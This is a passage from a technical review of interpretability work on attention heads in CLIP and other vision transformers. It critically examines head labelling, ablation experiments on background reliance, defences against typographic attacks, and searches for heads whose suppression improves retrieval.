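CompAlign does best, though fewer than two classes in ten match on average. Two random lists of ten from 1,000 classes would have a match rate of 0.01, so the translation clearly preserves some information. Exact matching is also harsh, since it gives no credit for "filing cabinet" in place of "medicine cabinet". But some mismatches in the example from Balasubramanian and colleagues are not close. The classes from DeiT's own classifier are all furniture, fittings and rooms, while the translated list has some of these but also a snorkel, a red wolf, a mushroom and a terrier. Errors like these are a reason for caution about naming a single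 head of DeiT or DINO from such a list.

#### Scoring properties instead of naming heads

Balasubramanian and colleagues don't rely on names for most of their analysis. They give every pair of a component and a property a score. For the property "location", they encode seven words (sea, beach, forest, desert, city, sky and marsh) with CLIP and turn the resulting vectors into perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$. The score of component $i$ is

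$$s_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{corr}\Big(\langle f_i(c_i), b_j\rangle,\; \big\langle \textstyle\sum_l f_l(c_l),\, b_j\big\rangle\Big)$$

with the correlation taken over the ImageNet validation images. A component scores high if its output rises and falls with the whole representation along those directions.

Correlation ignores the size of a component's contribution. A component that always supplies a hundredth of the representation's "forest" value correlates with it perfectly, and so does one that always supplies nine tenths. The score can also confuse properties that occur together. Camels in photographs tend to stand in deserts, so a component that detects camels will also score higher for location.

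To validate the score, Balasubramanian and colleagues compared it with a second measure they call a proxy for the ground truth. This measure is the correlation between each translated component's similarity to a text and the CLIP image vector's similarity to the same text. They used both measures to rank the components for each property and the properties for each component, then computed the rank correlation between the two measures, where 1 means identical order.

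| Model | Ranking components for a property | Ranking properties for a component |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 0.684 | 0.531 |
| DINO | 0.723 | 0.714 |
| DINOv2 | 0.703 | 0.716 |
| Swin | 0.801 | 0.628 |
| MaxViT | 0.849 | 0.681 |

For individual properties, the agreement on components ranges from 0.510 for shape in DINOv2 to 0.912 for location in Swin.

These figures are high, but the check is hardly independent. Both measures use the same translated components and CLIP's text vectors. The main difference is that one uses the sum of the translated components as its reference and the other uses CLIP's image vector, and CompAlign's training makes these two references agree. The maps were also trained on the same ImageNet validation images used to compute the scores. This setup would produce a substantial correlation even if the translation misrepresented what DINO's heads do. The match rate, whose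 reference comes from outside CLIP, is a much weaker result at 0.185.

A more independent test would use artificial images in which colour, shape and background are known and vary separately. One could then correlate each component's untranslated output with these values, without using CLIP.

### Specialised heads or features spread over many heads?

"Specialised" can mean that a head deals with only one property, or that a property belongs to only one head. There is fair evidence that some CLIP heads deal mostly with one property, but the same property usually appears in several heads. Among the 64 heads that Gandelsman and colleagues labelled, the top five descriptions are all colours and tones for at least four heads, and all places for three.

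Balasubramanian and colleagues argue that components and properties don't match one to one, so they prefer a continuous score. They ranked DeiT's components by location score and used them in groups of three to search for pictures of forests and beaches. Many groups found suitable pictures, and the results got worse only gradually down the ranking. They report that in the models trained on ImageNet, including DINO, many components encode the same property. In Swin and MaxViT, single components respond only weakly to any property but encode it well in combination. Searching for pictures that share one property with a given picture took about nine components in these two models and about three in the others.

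Part of the difference may arise because the analysis splits Swin and MaxViT into more than twice as many components as DeiT and DINO, and smaller components tend to respond more weakly. In every model except CLIP, errors in translation would also make the heads' roles look less distinct and their features more widely spread than they are.

One experiment avoids most of this problem and supports the idea that components specialise to some degree. Balasubramanian and colleagues picked the components whose score for one property most exceeded their scores for all the others, then compared images using those components' untranslated outputs. They used CLIP to help select the components but not to compare the images. For a leopard-print handbag, one model's "pattern" components returned leopards, while its "fabric" components returned other glossy bags. However, they tuned the number of components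 for each image, so the examples are better evidence that components can separate properties this way than that they usually do.

#### Object heads in DINO

Recent work on DINO describes heads by where they divide an image rather than in words. In *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) measured how similar each head's queries, keys and values are between every pair of patches. They averaged the three similarity maps for each head, then sorted all the network's heads into five clusters for each image. They treated the cluster with the most final-layer heads as object-centric.

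Over 4,000 photographs, many heads in layers 8 to 10 of a 12-layer model regularly fell into this cluster, while 4 of the 12 heads in the final layer seldom did. The final layer appears the most object-centric partly because the method uses its heads to choose the cluster, but the presence of earlier heads in the cluster is a real finding.

Rawlekar and colleagues then tested whether the selected heads help find objects without using labels. The baseline, TokenCut, separates object from background using the keys of all final-layer heads. The table gives the DINOv3 results as the percentage of images with a correctly placed box.

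| Heads used | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| all in the final layer (TokenCut) | 26.0 | 30.3 | 19.8 |
| object-centric heads in the final layer | 27.5 | 31.4 | 20.5 |
| object-centric heads in all layers | 30.8 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

Most of the gain comes from adding earlier layers, which is good evidence that those layers also contain usable information about objects. The smaller gain from dropping some final-layer heads is harder to interpret, because the new method also uses queries and values, while TokenCut uses only keys. The comparison also doesn't test an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Even if a head helps an outside algorithm find objects, DINO itself may not rely on it.

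*Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes a related division in vision transformers where every patch can attend to every other. Some heads attend mainly to foreground objects and others to the background, and the pattern holds across different kinds of scenes. These roles are much coarser than "colour" or "counting". They also describe where a head attends, whereas TextSpan describes what the head outputs. A head that attends to a dog could be passing on the dog's colour, shape or class.

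#### Training heads to specialise

Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, trained attention heads to specialise. They found that most heads in the last layer of an ordinary DINOv2 concentrate on the centre of the image, averaged over many images. Their method picks a random box in an image and keeps only the heads in the student's last layer that attend most to the box. It sets the other heads to zero and scales up the remaining ones to compensate. The student receives the whole image, but its output must match the teacher's output for the box alone. A second loss matches the heads that attend outside the box with the teacher's output for an image in which the box is masked.

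With both losses, different heads came to cover different parts of the image. Segmentation based on the attention maps improved from 63.7 to 67.3 mIoU on ImageNet pictures and from 58.1 to 60.7 on PASCAL VOC, while either loss alone made little difference. Classification became slightly worse. Nozawa and colleagues note that heads in standard DINOv2 already differ in the content they attend to, so the new losses add a division by position. How far heads specialise depends on the training as well as the architecture, and more specialised heads don't necessarily improve classification.

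### From a label to evidence of use

A label describes what a head's output varies with. Whether the model's answers depend on that variation is a separate question. In CLIP, a head with output $c$ adds

$$\langle c,\; t_a - t_b\rangle$$

to the margin between classes $a$ and $b$, where $t_a$ and $t_b$ are their text vectors and the normalisation scale stays fixed. A colour head may well affect the choice between a lemon and a lime but have little influence on the choice between a violin and a cello. TextSpan picks the directions of greatest variance without regard to any such choice, so the variation that decides a particular task may be too small to appear in the label.

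Disabling the heads that share a label can test whether the model uses the property the label names. Madasu and colleagues disabled heads by setting their attention weights to zero in the running model. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, disabling the location heads lowered accuracy at naming the country where a photograph was taken from 22.81% to 14.09%, while disabling heads with unrelated labels had little effect. Both results are what one would expect if the label identifies something the model uses. They list only one head labelled "Locations" and two labelled "Settings" for this model, so the drop apparently comes from very few heads.

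Their more general claim, that coherent heads matter most, has weaker support. Removing the heads with the highest consistency scores did more damage than removing as many random heads. But in the same ViT-B/16, six of the ten top-scoring heads are in the last layer, where heads affect the output directly, and the random selection doesn't match the heads by layer. The claim also has a clear exception in the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, where removing the 13 most coherent heads lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, from 82.82% to 78.91%, while removing the six or so least coherent heads lowered it to 75.38%. A head without a nameable role can evidently be important, although setting heads to zero may also have removed constants that the model needed.

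Removing the coherent heads usually did less harm in the larger ViT-L/14 models. Madasu and colleagues take this as a sign that features are more distributed in these models. The harm would also be smaller if the remaining heads compensated for the removed ones, and a ViT-L has many more heads left to do so.

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that text-generating models, including some that take images as input, use the concepts their heads encode. They ranked heads by their relevance to a concept and edited as few as 1% of them, which suppressed or enhanced the concept in the model's output, depending on the edit. Enhancement is stronger evidence than suppression, because general damage to a model could easily make it stop mentioning a concept but would rarely make it mention that concept more.

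## Does removing the heads tied to a property stop the model using it?

Ablating the heads tied to a property makes a model rely on it less, but some reliance remains in the two best-studied cases, the scenery behind a bird and a word written on an object. Both can mislead CLIP, so removing the right heads should make its answers more accurate. A gain in accuracy is more informative than a loss, because almost any damage to a network can lower its accuracy. But a gain isn't conclusive, since removing random heads sometimes raises accuracy too.

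### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset made by pasting cut-out photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto scenes of water or land. The classifier's task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart. Models do well when bird and scene match, as with a duck on a lake, and much worse when they don't. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

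Gandelsman and colleagues marked by hand the CLIP heads whose TextSpan descriptions concerned places or scenery. They replaced each of these heads' direct contribution with its mean, then classified the birds zero-shot. As a control, they ablated ten random heads in each of five trials and reported only the best result. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Intact | Location heads ablated | Random heads ablated (best of five) |
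|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

The location heads did better than the best random draw in all three models. If they were no different from random heads, they would beat all five random draws about one time in six, so this result in one model would be weak evidence, but the same result in all three is more convincing.

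Ablating ten random heads raised worst-group accuracy by up to 10 points. Several CLIP heads carry location, so a random ten may well include some of them. Worst-group accuracy can also rise without the model relying any less on the background. The intact ViT-L classifies 66.2% of waterbirds on land correctly and 47.7% of landbirds on water. If an ablation only moved every image slightly towards "landbird", accuracy would rise for landbirds and fall for waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy could then reach roughly 57%, the midpoint of the two figures. The best random trial reached 57.7%. Gandelsman and colleagues don't give the random trials' results by group, so this explanation remains untested.

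It can't explain what the location heads did. The next table shows accuracy for each group before and after their ablation. The last row is an average gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds, calculated from the four groups as

$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_{\text{water, water}} - a_{\text{water, land}}) + (a_{\text{land, land}} - a_{\text{land, water}})\right]$$

where $a$ is accuracy, the first subscript is the kind of bird and the second is the background.

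| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| waterbird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| landbird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| landbird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
| background gap | 36.6 → 17.9 | 37.0 → 18.2 | 29.0 → 14.6 |

Accuracy rose for both mismatched groups in every model, which a shift towards predicting one class could not cause. The gap fell by about half in each model, including ViT-H, although ViT-H's worst-group accuracy barely improved. ViT-H already classified too many birds as landbirds, and did so slightly more often after the ablation, which held down its accuracy for waterbirds on land.

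Roughly half of the background's effect on accuracy remains after the ablation. Some of it may come from heads whose descriptions don't mention places. The location heads may also still contribute, because the experiment removed only their direct effects and later heads still received their output.

The control is hard to judge from the paper's description. Gandelsman and colleagues don't say how many location heads they removed, so ten random heads may be too few or too many for a fair comparison. They also don't say whether the random heads came from the last four layers, where nearly all the direct effects are. The main text describes mean-ablation, but a caption in the appendix describes zeroing. The difference could matter a good deal with only two classes, because zeroing also removes a head's average output, which pushes all images towards the same answer.

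### The same test on six models

Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated the test on CLIP and five other models. They first regenerated the dataset without background pictures that contained birds, because "waterbird" is a defensible answer for a lake scene that already has ducks in it, whatever bird is pasted on top. They then chose the ten components in each model that scored high for location but not for the bird class, and replaced each one's contribution with its mean over Waterbirds. Accuracies are again in per cent, and the gap is the same measure as before, calculated from their results by group.

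| Model | Worst-group accuracy | Background gap |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7 → 74.4 | 41.4 → 9.1 |
| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 22.8 → 12.5 |
| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 16.8 → 2.3 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 97.8 | 2.8 → 1.4 |
| Swin | 83.4 → 87.1 | 12.8 → 9.5 |
| MaxViT | 77.7 → 81.4 | 17.8 → 12.9 |

The study had no random control. In the earlier study, ablating random heads raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy by as much as 10 points, so the 3.7-point gains in Swin and MaxViT can't be confidently credited to the choice of components. DINO's result is harder to explain as an effect of random ablation, because both of its mismatched groups gained 11 points and the gap almost disappeared. DINOv2 hardly relied on the background before ablation, so there was little reliance to remove.

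Ten components are also a much smaller share of Swin and MaxViT, because the decomposition splits these models into more than twice as many components as DeiT and the DINO models. Removing ten should therefore have a weaker effect in Swin and MaxViT, even if all the models store location in the same way.

Both studies include an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, and the gain was twice as large in the second (23.7 points against 11.9). The cleaner dataset may account for some of the difference, but the choice of components probably matters too. Scoring components for location and against "bird" may be a better way to choose them than having a person read lists of descriptions.

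The larger gain came with a drop in CLIP's accuracy on birds shown against matching backgrounds, from 92.0% to 81.4% for waterbirds on water and from 94.8% to 85.7% for landbirds on land. Some loss is inevitable, because the matching background used to help. But accuracy would also fall if the ablated components had carried information about the birds, and these results can't distinguish the two explanations. Testing CLIP on pictures of birds against plain grey could, since losing only background information should do no harm there, but neither study did this.

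### Words that override the picture

In a typographic attack, CLIP may classify a photograph of a cat as a goose because someone has written "Goose" on it. Jiang and colleagues blocked such attacks by erasing the patches with the writing, but did not identify the heads that collect the word from those patches. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for those heads in five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG.

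They began with ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and printed the name of a wrong class at a random place on each picture. At every layer they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to predict the object and one to predict the written word. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually through the network. The word probe's accuracy was very low in the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half and passed 99% at the last layer in every model.

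Attention sublayers raised the accuracy of both probes, while MLPs tended to lower it. Hufe and colleagues suggest that the MLPs compress or discard information, but a linear probe's accuracy could also fall if the MLPs only changed how the information is encoded. The probes also don't show what MLPs do at the patch tokens, where much of the letter recognition may happen. The results still justify looking for heads that move information about text to the class token.

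#### How Dyslexify chooses heads

Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained little writing. For each head they measured how much of the class token's attention to the patches fell on the text:

$$T = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

Here $A_t(x)$ is the attention weight from the class token to patch $t$ on image $x$. A few heads in the ViT-B, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. The written word became readable only after the layers containing these heads.

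A high score makes a head a candidate. The procedure takes the heads in descending order of $T$ and tests the effect of ablating each one together with those already chosen. It skips a head that doesn't improve accuracy on the pictures with misleading words. It stops when accuracy on ordinary pictures has fallen by one percentage point, or after ten skipped heads in a row. This selected 8 heads in ViT-B and between 24 and 29 in each of the larger models. (The paper gives the share in ViT-L as 10.1%, but it counts 288 heads in a model that has 384. The correct figure is 7.6%.)

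The ablation sets a chosen head's output to zero at the class token only. The patch tokens still receive the head's output, so the experiment blocks only one route for the text.

#### Gains, costs and what the model can still read

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100 in per cent. "Blurred" refers to a defence that uses text-recognition software to find the writing and then blurs it, without changing CLIP. The last column comes from a separate test in which CLIP has to choose which word from a short list appears in a picture.

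| Model | No added word | Misleading word | Misleading word, heads ablated | Misleading word, blurred | Word recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 79.8 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 83.7 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 83.2 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

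Ablating the heads recovers between 60% and 73% of the accuracy lost to the added word. The blurred pictures are a fairer baseline than the untouched ones, because a printed word also covers part of the object. Against that baseline, ablation restores nearly all of ViT-B's accuracy, leaving it less than two points short, but it leaves ViT-G almost 11 points short.

Hufe and colleagues report no random-head control, but their blurring experiment partly makes up for this. When they blurred the word and also ablated the heads, accuracy differed by at most 1.1 points from blurring alone, and was usually slightly lower. The benefit of the ablation therefore depends on a readable word, which would be odd if it came from a general shift in the model's answers.

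After the ablation, word recognition accuracy fell by more than half in ViT-B, but ViT-H still picked the right word for about half the pictures, down from nearly two thirds. Yet the ablation protected ViT-H against misleading words about as well as it protected ViT-B. Evidently, a word can lose most of its influence on which object the model chooses while much of the information about the word stays available.

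The gains carried over to three other collections of pictures, which show everyday objects with misleading words, many on sticky notes. Accuracy there rose by 9 to 31 points. Ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell by at most 0.7 points, but the procedure had this limit built in. On two other datasets, which are a better test of the damage, the largest losses were 1.2 points for food and 1.7 points for types of aircraft, both in ViT-L.

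The result for a skin-cancer classifier based on CLIP is less clear. On one melanoma dataset, ablation raised accuracy under attack from 62.1% to 81.4% and barely changed ordinary accuracy. But on HAM10k, another set of skin images, ablation also raised accuracy without any added text, from 35.7% to 40.2%. Perhaps some of those images contain marks that resemble writing. If not, the heads must do something besides transmit text.

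#### Turning the heads up and down

Hufe and colleagues also varied the chosen heads' attention instead of deleting the heads. They set the class token's attention to itself to a value $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and scaled its attention to the patches so that the total stayed at 1. Raising $\alpha$ weakened the misleading word's effect, and lowering $\alpha$ strengthened it. General damage to the network could hardly explain both effects.

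They looked most closely at the ViT-B head with the highest attention score, which is in layer 6. It attended more to the patches when pictures had added words. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, its attention fell into two clusters, and the higher one contained pictures with incidental text, such as watermarks and copyright notices. That text wasn't added for the experiment, so the head doesn't merely respond to an artefact of the printed labels.

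### Finding text heads without class labels

Dyslexify needs thousands of labelled pictures and many trial ablations. It also scores heads first by where the class token attends, but a head that attends to a label on a bottle might pass on the label's colour rather than its text. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) try to address both problems in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*.

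They add text to the margins of 1,280 unlabelled pictures and draw many random directions in each head's output space. Let $V_j$ be the strength of such a direction in the value vector at token $j$, and $A_j$ the class token's attention to that token. The head then passes on $F = \sum_j A_j V_j$ of the direction. With $s_j$ for the attention score before the softmax, the effect of attending slightly more to token $j$ is

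$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j (V_j - F)$$

This value is positive where the token carries more of the direction than the head's weighted average. Liu and colleagues average the positive values separately over patches with text and patches without text, then divide the text average by the sum of the two. For example, if the averages are 3 and 1, the score is 0.75. They average each head's scores over all directions and pictures, and select the heads more than one standard deviation above their layer's mean. They search only the last fifth of the blocks.

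They disable a selected head by making the class token attend only to itself, which is the $\alpha = 1$ setting from Dyslexify. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five OpenCLIP models. Defense-Prefix is an older method that trains an extra token for the text encoder. IN-100-Text is a new set of ImageNet pictures to which an image editor added words in forms such as neon signs, billboards and watermarks.

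| Method | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | IN-100-Text | ImageNet-100, no added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact models | 55.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| Dyslexify, as first published | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | – | 81.0 |
| Dyslexify, rerun with less data | 67.0 | 67.6 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 81.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 81.0 |

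The label-free method does best on average and lowers ordinary accuracy by about the same amount. On ViT-L, however, it scores 68.9% on PAINT, compared with 76.4% for the published Dyslexify. Differences of a few points for a single model mean little on PAINT, which has only 110 pictures, or on Disentangling, which has fewer than 200.

Liu and colleagues also report how often a model answers with the misleading word, which is a more direct measure of whether it still uses the text. On RTA-100, this share fell from 42.0% to 14.4% in ViT-H. On Disentangling, it fell from 44.4% to 11.7% in ViT-B. Accuracy there reached 88.3%, so the misleading word accounted for all the remaining errors.

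Removing more heads doesn't seem to fully stop the model using text in images. In ViT-H, removing the four heads selected by a strict threshold raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 66.5%. Removing the 15 selected by the standard threshold gave 76.3%, while removing the 24 selected by a loose one gave 75.9%. The text's remaining effect apparently doesn't depend on the next nine heads in the ranking.

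The search sets its threshold relative to each layer, so it will usually pick some heads in every layer, even if none of them specialise in text. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four sets of random directions and got very stable results. This tests the ranking's stability but doesn't replace a comparison with random heads, which they don't report.

They also tried the method on the image encoders of seven vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. These encoders often have no class token and the models use all the patch tokens, so they set the selected heads' outputs to zero at every token. Average accuracy on questions with misleading text in the picture rose by 0.01 to 1.7 points. Hufe and colleagues had warned that text can reach such systems through the patches even if no head carries it to the class token.

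*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), from the same group as the random-direction method, replaces the random directions with learned ones. It trains a separate sparse encoder for each head, which describes the head's output as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Besides a text score like the one above, the paper uses the average similarity of the images that activate a feature. This similarity is high for a feature that responds to Siamese cats and lower for one that responds to a written word, because images containing the word may share little except the lettering.

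The paper reports improvements of up to 46.9% across five CLIP models and four benchmarks, with a loss of up to 1% on ordinary pictures. If the 46.9% is in percentage points, it exceeds the largest gain from random directions, 36.1 points, but comparing two methods by their best single results is a poor way to rank them.

A more useful addition is a switch that leaves a text head alone until its output is unusually large. With $\varphi(x)$ for the length of the vector that the head adds to the class token, the method disables the head only if

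$$\frac{\varphi(x) - \mu}{\sigma} > \theta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\varphi$ on pictures without text, and $\theta$ is a chosen threshold. The paper reports almost no loss of ordinary accuracy with this version. That also supports the view that the heads respond to text, since they seldom exceed the threshold when there is none.

### How much a selective change proves

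Suppose an object adds 3 to the score of its own class. A misleading word adds 2 to the score of another class through some middle-layer heads and 2 more through some late heads, so the model picks the word's class by 4 to 3. Ablating either group of heads cuts the word's contribution to 2, and the model picks the object's class. Two research teams could each find one group, show that removing it restores the right answer, and conclude that they had located where the model processes text, even though half of the text signal remained in both experiments.

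Something like this may be happening in ViT-B. Dyslexify's highest-ranked head is in layer 6, which the search by Liu and colleagues didn't cover. Yet the two methods reach nearly the same accuracy on RTA-100 (68.3% and 68.7%) and similar accuracy on the other two shared benchmarks. If ablating heads restores the correct answer, those heads contributed to the word's effect on the model's answer, but other heads may also carry the word, and the information may still be present after the ablation.

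Testing what information remains after ablation would require a new probe. Hufe and colleagues could retrain their word probe on the ablated model, and a similar probe could test for water or land in the ablated Waterbirds representations.

Heads that carry several properties cause the opposite problem, because ablating them removes more than their labels suggest. Even a pure text head carries useful words as well as misleading ones, which explains the drop in word recognition. Similarly, Madasu and colleagues found that disabling location heads made CLIP worse at naming the country where a photograph was taken. The ablations can therefore separate text from objects, or scenery from birds, but not misleading cues from helpful ones. This could be a bigger problem for cues that are hard to separate from legitimate content, such as the demographic associations examined in *Locating Demographic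 Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*.

How researchers chose the heads also matters. If they try enough heads on a small test set and keep those that raise the score, some will do so by luck, and the final score on that set will be too high. Gandelsman and colleagues avoided this by choosing heads based on the heads' descriptions. Balasubramanian and colleagues chose components using ImageNet pictures, although they took the replacement means from Waterbirds itself. Dyslexify selects heads by their effect on accuracy, but it uses about 100,000 training pictures, so luck plays little part. The greater risk is that the chosen heads suit only one style of printed label, but the gains on sticky notes largely answer that concern.

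A good random control would draw the same number of heads from the same layers, preferably heads with outputs of similar size, and include the full range of results for every group of images. For Dyslexify, random heads alone would be too weak a control, because the method also discards every head that fails to help. A fair comparison would run the same search with the heads in random order. If that search found an equally good set, the attention score would have added nothing, even though the heads the search found do transmit text.

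## Do the effects of single heads add up?

Suppose two heads carry the same information about an image. The model classifies 90% of the test images correctly with either head or both, and 50% with neither. Ablating either head alone doesn't change accuracy, but ablating both lowers it by 40 points. A researcher who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, divides the joint drop between the heads. It averages the drop that a head causes over every order in which one could remove the heads. With $a_{12}$ for the accuracy with both heads, $a_1$ or $a_2$ with only one of them and $a_\varnothing$ with neither, head 1 receives

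$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left[(a_{12}-a_2)+(a_1-a_\varnothing)\right] = \tfrac12\left[(90-90)+(90-50)\right] = 20$$

Head 2 receives the same, so the two shares add up to the joint drop of 40. But the Shapley value can't show whether two heads duplicate each other or depend on each other:

| | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with both heads | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy with one head | 90% | 50% |
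| Accuracy with neither | 50% | 50% |
| Drop when one head is ablated | 0 | 40 |
| Drop when both are ablated | 40 | 40 |
| Shapley value of each head | 20 | 20 |

If both heads are needed, the drops from ablating each one alone add up to 80, twice the loss from ablating both together. Telling the two cases apart requires both single and joint ablations.

The effects of single heads can fail to add up for two reasons. The first is the choice of score. If each of two heads adds 2 to the margin of the correct class and the rest of the model subtracts 1, the margin is 3 with both heads, 1 with one and −1 with neither. The effects on the margin add up, but the answer changes only when both heads are removed, so the effects on accuracy do not. The second reason is that later components may change their output in response to an ablation, so total effects may not add up even when the score is the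 margin.

### Suppressing 144 heads one at a time

In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a ViT-B from Chinese-CLIP, a family of CLIP models trained on about 200 million Chinese image-text pairs. They suppressed each head in turn during inference and measured how well the model found images from captions in COCO-CN, a set of photographs with Chinese descriptions. Their score was mean recall, the average of Recall@1, Recall@5 and Recall@10.

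To suppress a head, they shift its attention towards the class token. They multiply all attention weights on the patches by $\beta = 0.1$ and rescale the weights of each token so that they again sum to one. If a token gave the class token a share $A$ of its attention, the new share is

$$A' = \frac{A}{A + \beta(1-A)}$$

The method suppresses some heads much more than others. It raises the class token's share of attention from 20% to 71% in one head, but from 2% to only 17% in another, which leaves 83% of that head's attention on the patches. The class token also holds information about the image by the later layers, so even a strongly suppressed head can pass some of it on. The ablation is therefore partial, unlike replacement with a constant.

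The intact model had a mean recall of 79.9 on the validation set. Suppressing a single head changed this by at most 0.3 points for 112 of the 144 heads. The best result, 81.1, came from suppressing head 6 in layer 11, the last layer, and the worst, 76.2, came from suppressing head 1 in the same layer. Ten of the last layer's 12 heads changed the score by more than 0.3 points, compared with 22 of the 132 heads in the other layers. Early heads can also be important. Suppressing head 11 in layer 3 lowered mean recall to 77.2, although such an early head probably adds little directly to the final representation.

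Lin and colleagues then suppressed, all at once, the heads whose individual suppression had raised the score. Mean recall rose by 2.6 points to 82.5. This gain is far smaller than the sum of the individual gains. Their table of single-head results shows gains for at least 63 heads, which add up to about 17 points, and the five largest alone add up to 4.6.

Interaction between heads is only part of the reason. The validation set has 1,000 image-caption pairs, so a gain of 0.1 points in mean recall means three more hits across the three recall measures. Many of the 63 gains are this small and may be luck, and adding up only the positive results inflates the total. The test set gives a fairer figure because it was not used to choose the heads. On that set, suppressing the heads together raised mean recall by 1.5 points, from 81.1 to 82.6.

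### Searching for sets of heads

Ablating heads one at a time can't identify the best set to ablate, and a model with 144 heads has $2^{144}$ possible sets, about $2 \times 10^{43}$, which is too many to test. Lin and colleagues therefore search for a good set in two ways, which together they call the Attention Ablation Technique.

Their genetic search represents a set of heads as a string of 144 zeros and ones, where 1 means that the head is suppressed. It starts with a population of such strings (48 for a ViT-B). In each generation it favours the strings with the best scores, combines parts of them and flips some digits at random. The score of a string is

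$$\mathcal{F} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(S_i^{\text{pos}} - \max_{j \in \mathcal{H}_i} S_{i,j}^{\text{neg}}\right)$$

where $S_i^{\text{pos}}$ is the similarity between caption $i$ and its own image, and $S_{i,j}^{\text{neg}}$ its similarity to a wrong image $j$. The set $\mathcal{H}_i$ contains the wrong images that the intact model ranked highest for the caption, plus some random ones that change with every generation. A string does well if it widens the gap between the right image and the most tempting wrong one.

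The gradient search gives every head its own suppression factor

$$\beta_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(5\alpha_i)$$

and trains the numbers $\alpha_i$ with CLIP's usual contrastive loss, while all the model's weights stay frozen. Each $\alpha_i$ starts at 1, which makes $\beta_i$ about 0.99 and leaves the head almost untouched. The factor 5 pushes the $\beta_i$ towards 0 or 1 during training. This happened mostly in the deeper layers, while the factors in shallow layers stayed near their starting value.

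On the ViT-B from Chinese-CLIP, mean recall on the COCO-CN test set was 83.8 with the genetic search and 84.3 with the gradient search, compared with 82.6 for the set of individually harmful heads. The searches also optimise a finer score than recall, so not all of their advantage comes from accounting for interactions between heads.

Lin and colleagues applied the same searches to three OpenCLIP models, using 1,000 image-caption pairs from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The table gives mean recall on COCO's test images.

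| Model | Caption to image: intact | Genetic | Gradient | Image to caption: intact | Genetic | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 58.9 | 61.5 | 60.9 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 77.0 |
| ViT-L | 63.7 | 66.1 | 66.2 | 77.0 | 79.1 | 77.8 |
| ViT-H | 66.8 | 68.7 | 68.1 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 80.4 |

The genetic search suppressed 31% of the heads in ViT-B, 34% in ViT-L and 40% in ViT-H (about 45, 131 and 205 heads), mostly in the shallow and deep layers. So CLIP can get better at this task after losing the normal output of about a third or more of its heads, if they are the right combination. Lin and colleagues see the higher share in larger models as a sign of greater redundancy.

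### Harmful, or unsuited to the task?

Lin and colleagues call the suppressed heads "detrimental". They suggest that some encode signals irrelevant to the task and others have overfitted to noise in web captions. If a head had learned only noise, removing it should not hurt performance on any kind of image.

Results on other photographs partly support this idea. With the heads chosen on COCO, the ViT-B also improved on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, from 82.98 to 84.91. Choosing heads for Chinese-CLIP on Flickr30k's images instead of COCO-CN's added less than a point of mean recall. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 1,000 COCO-CN pairs matched or beat head suppression on COCO-CN's test set but did worse on the Chinese version of Flickr30k at all three model sizes.

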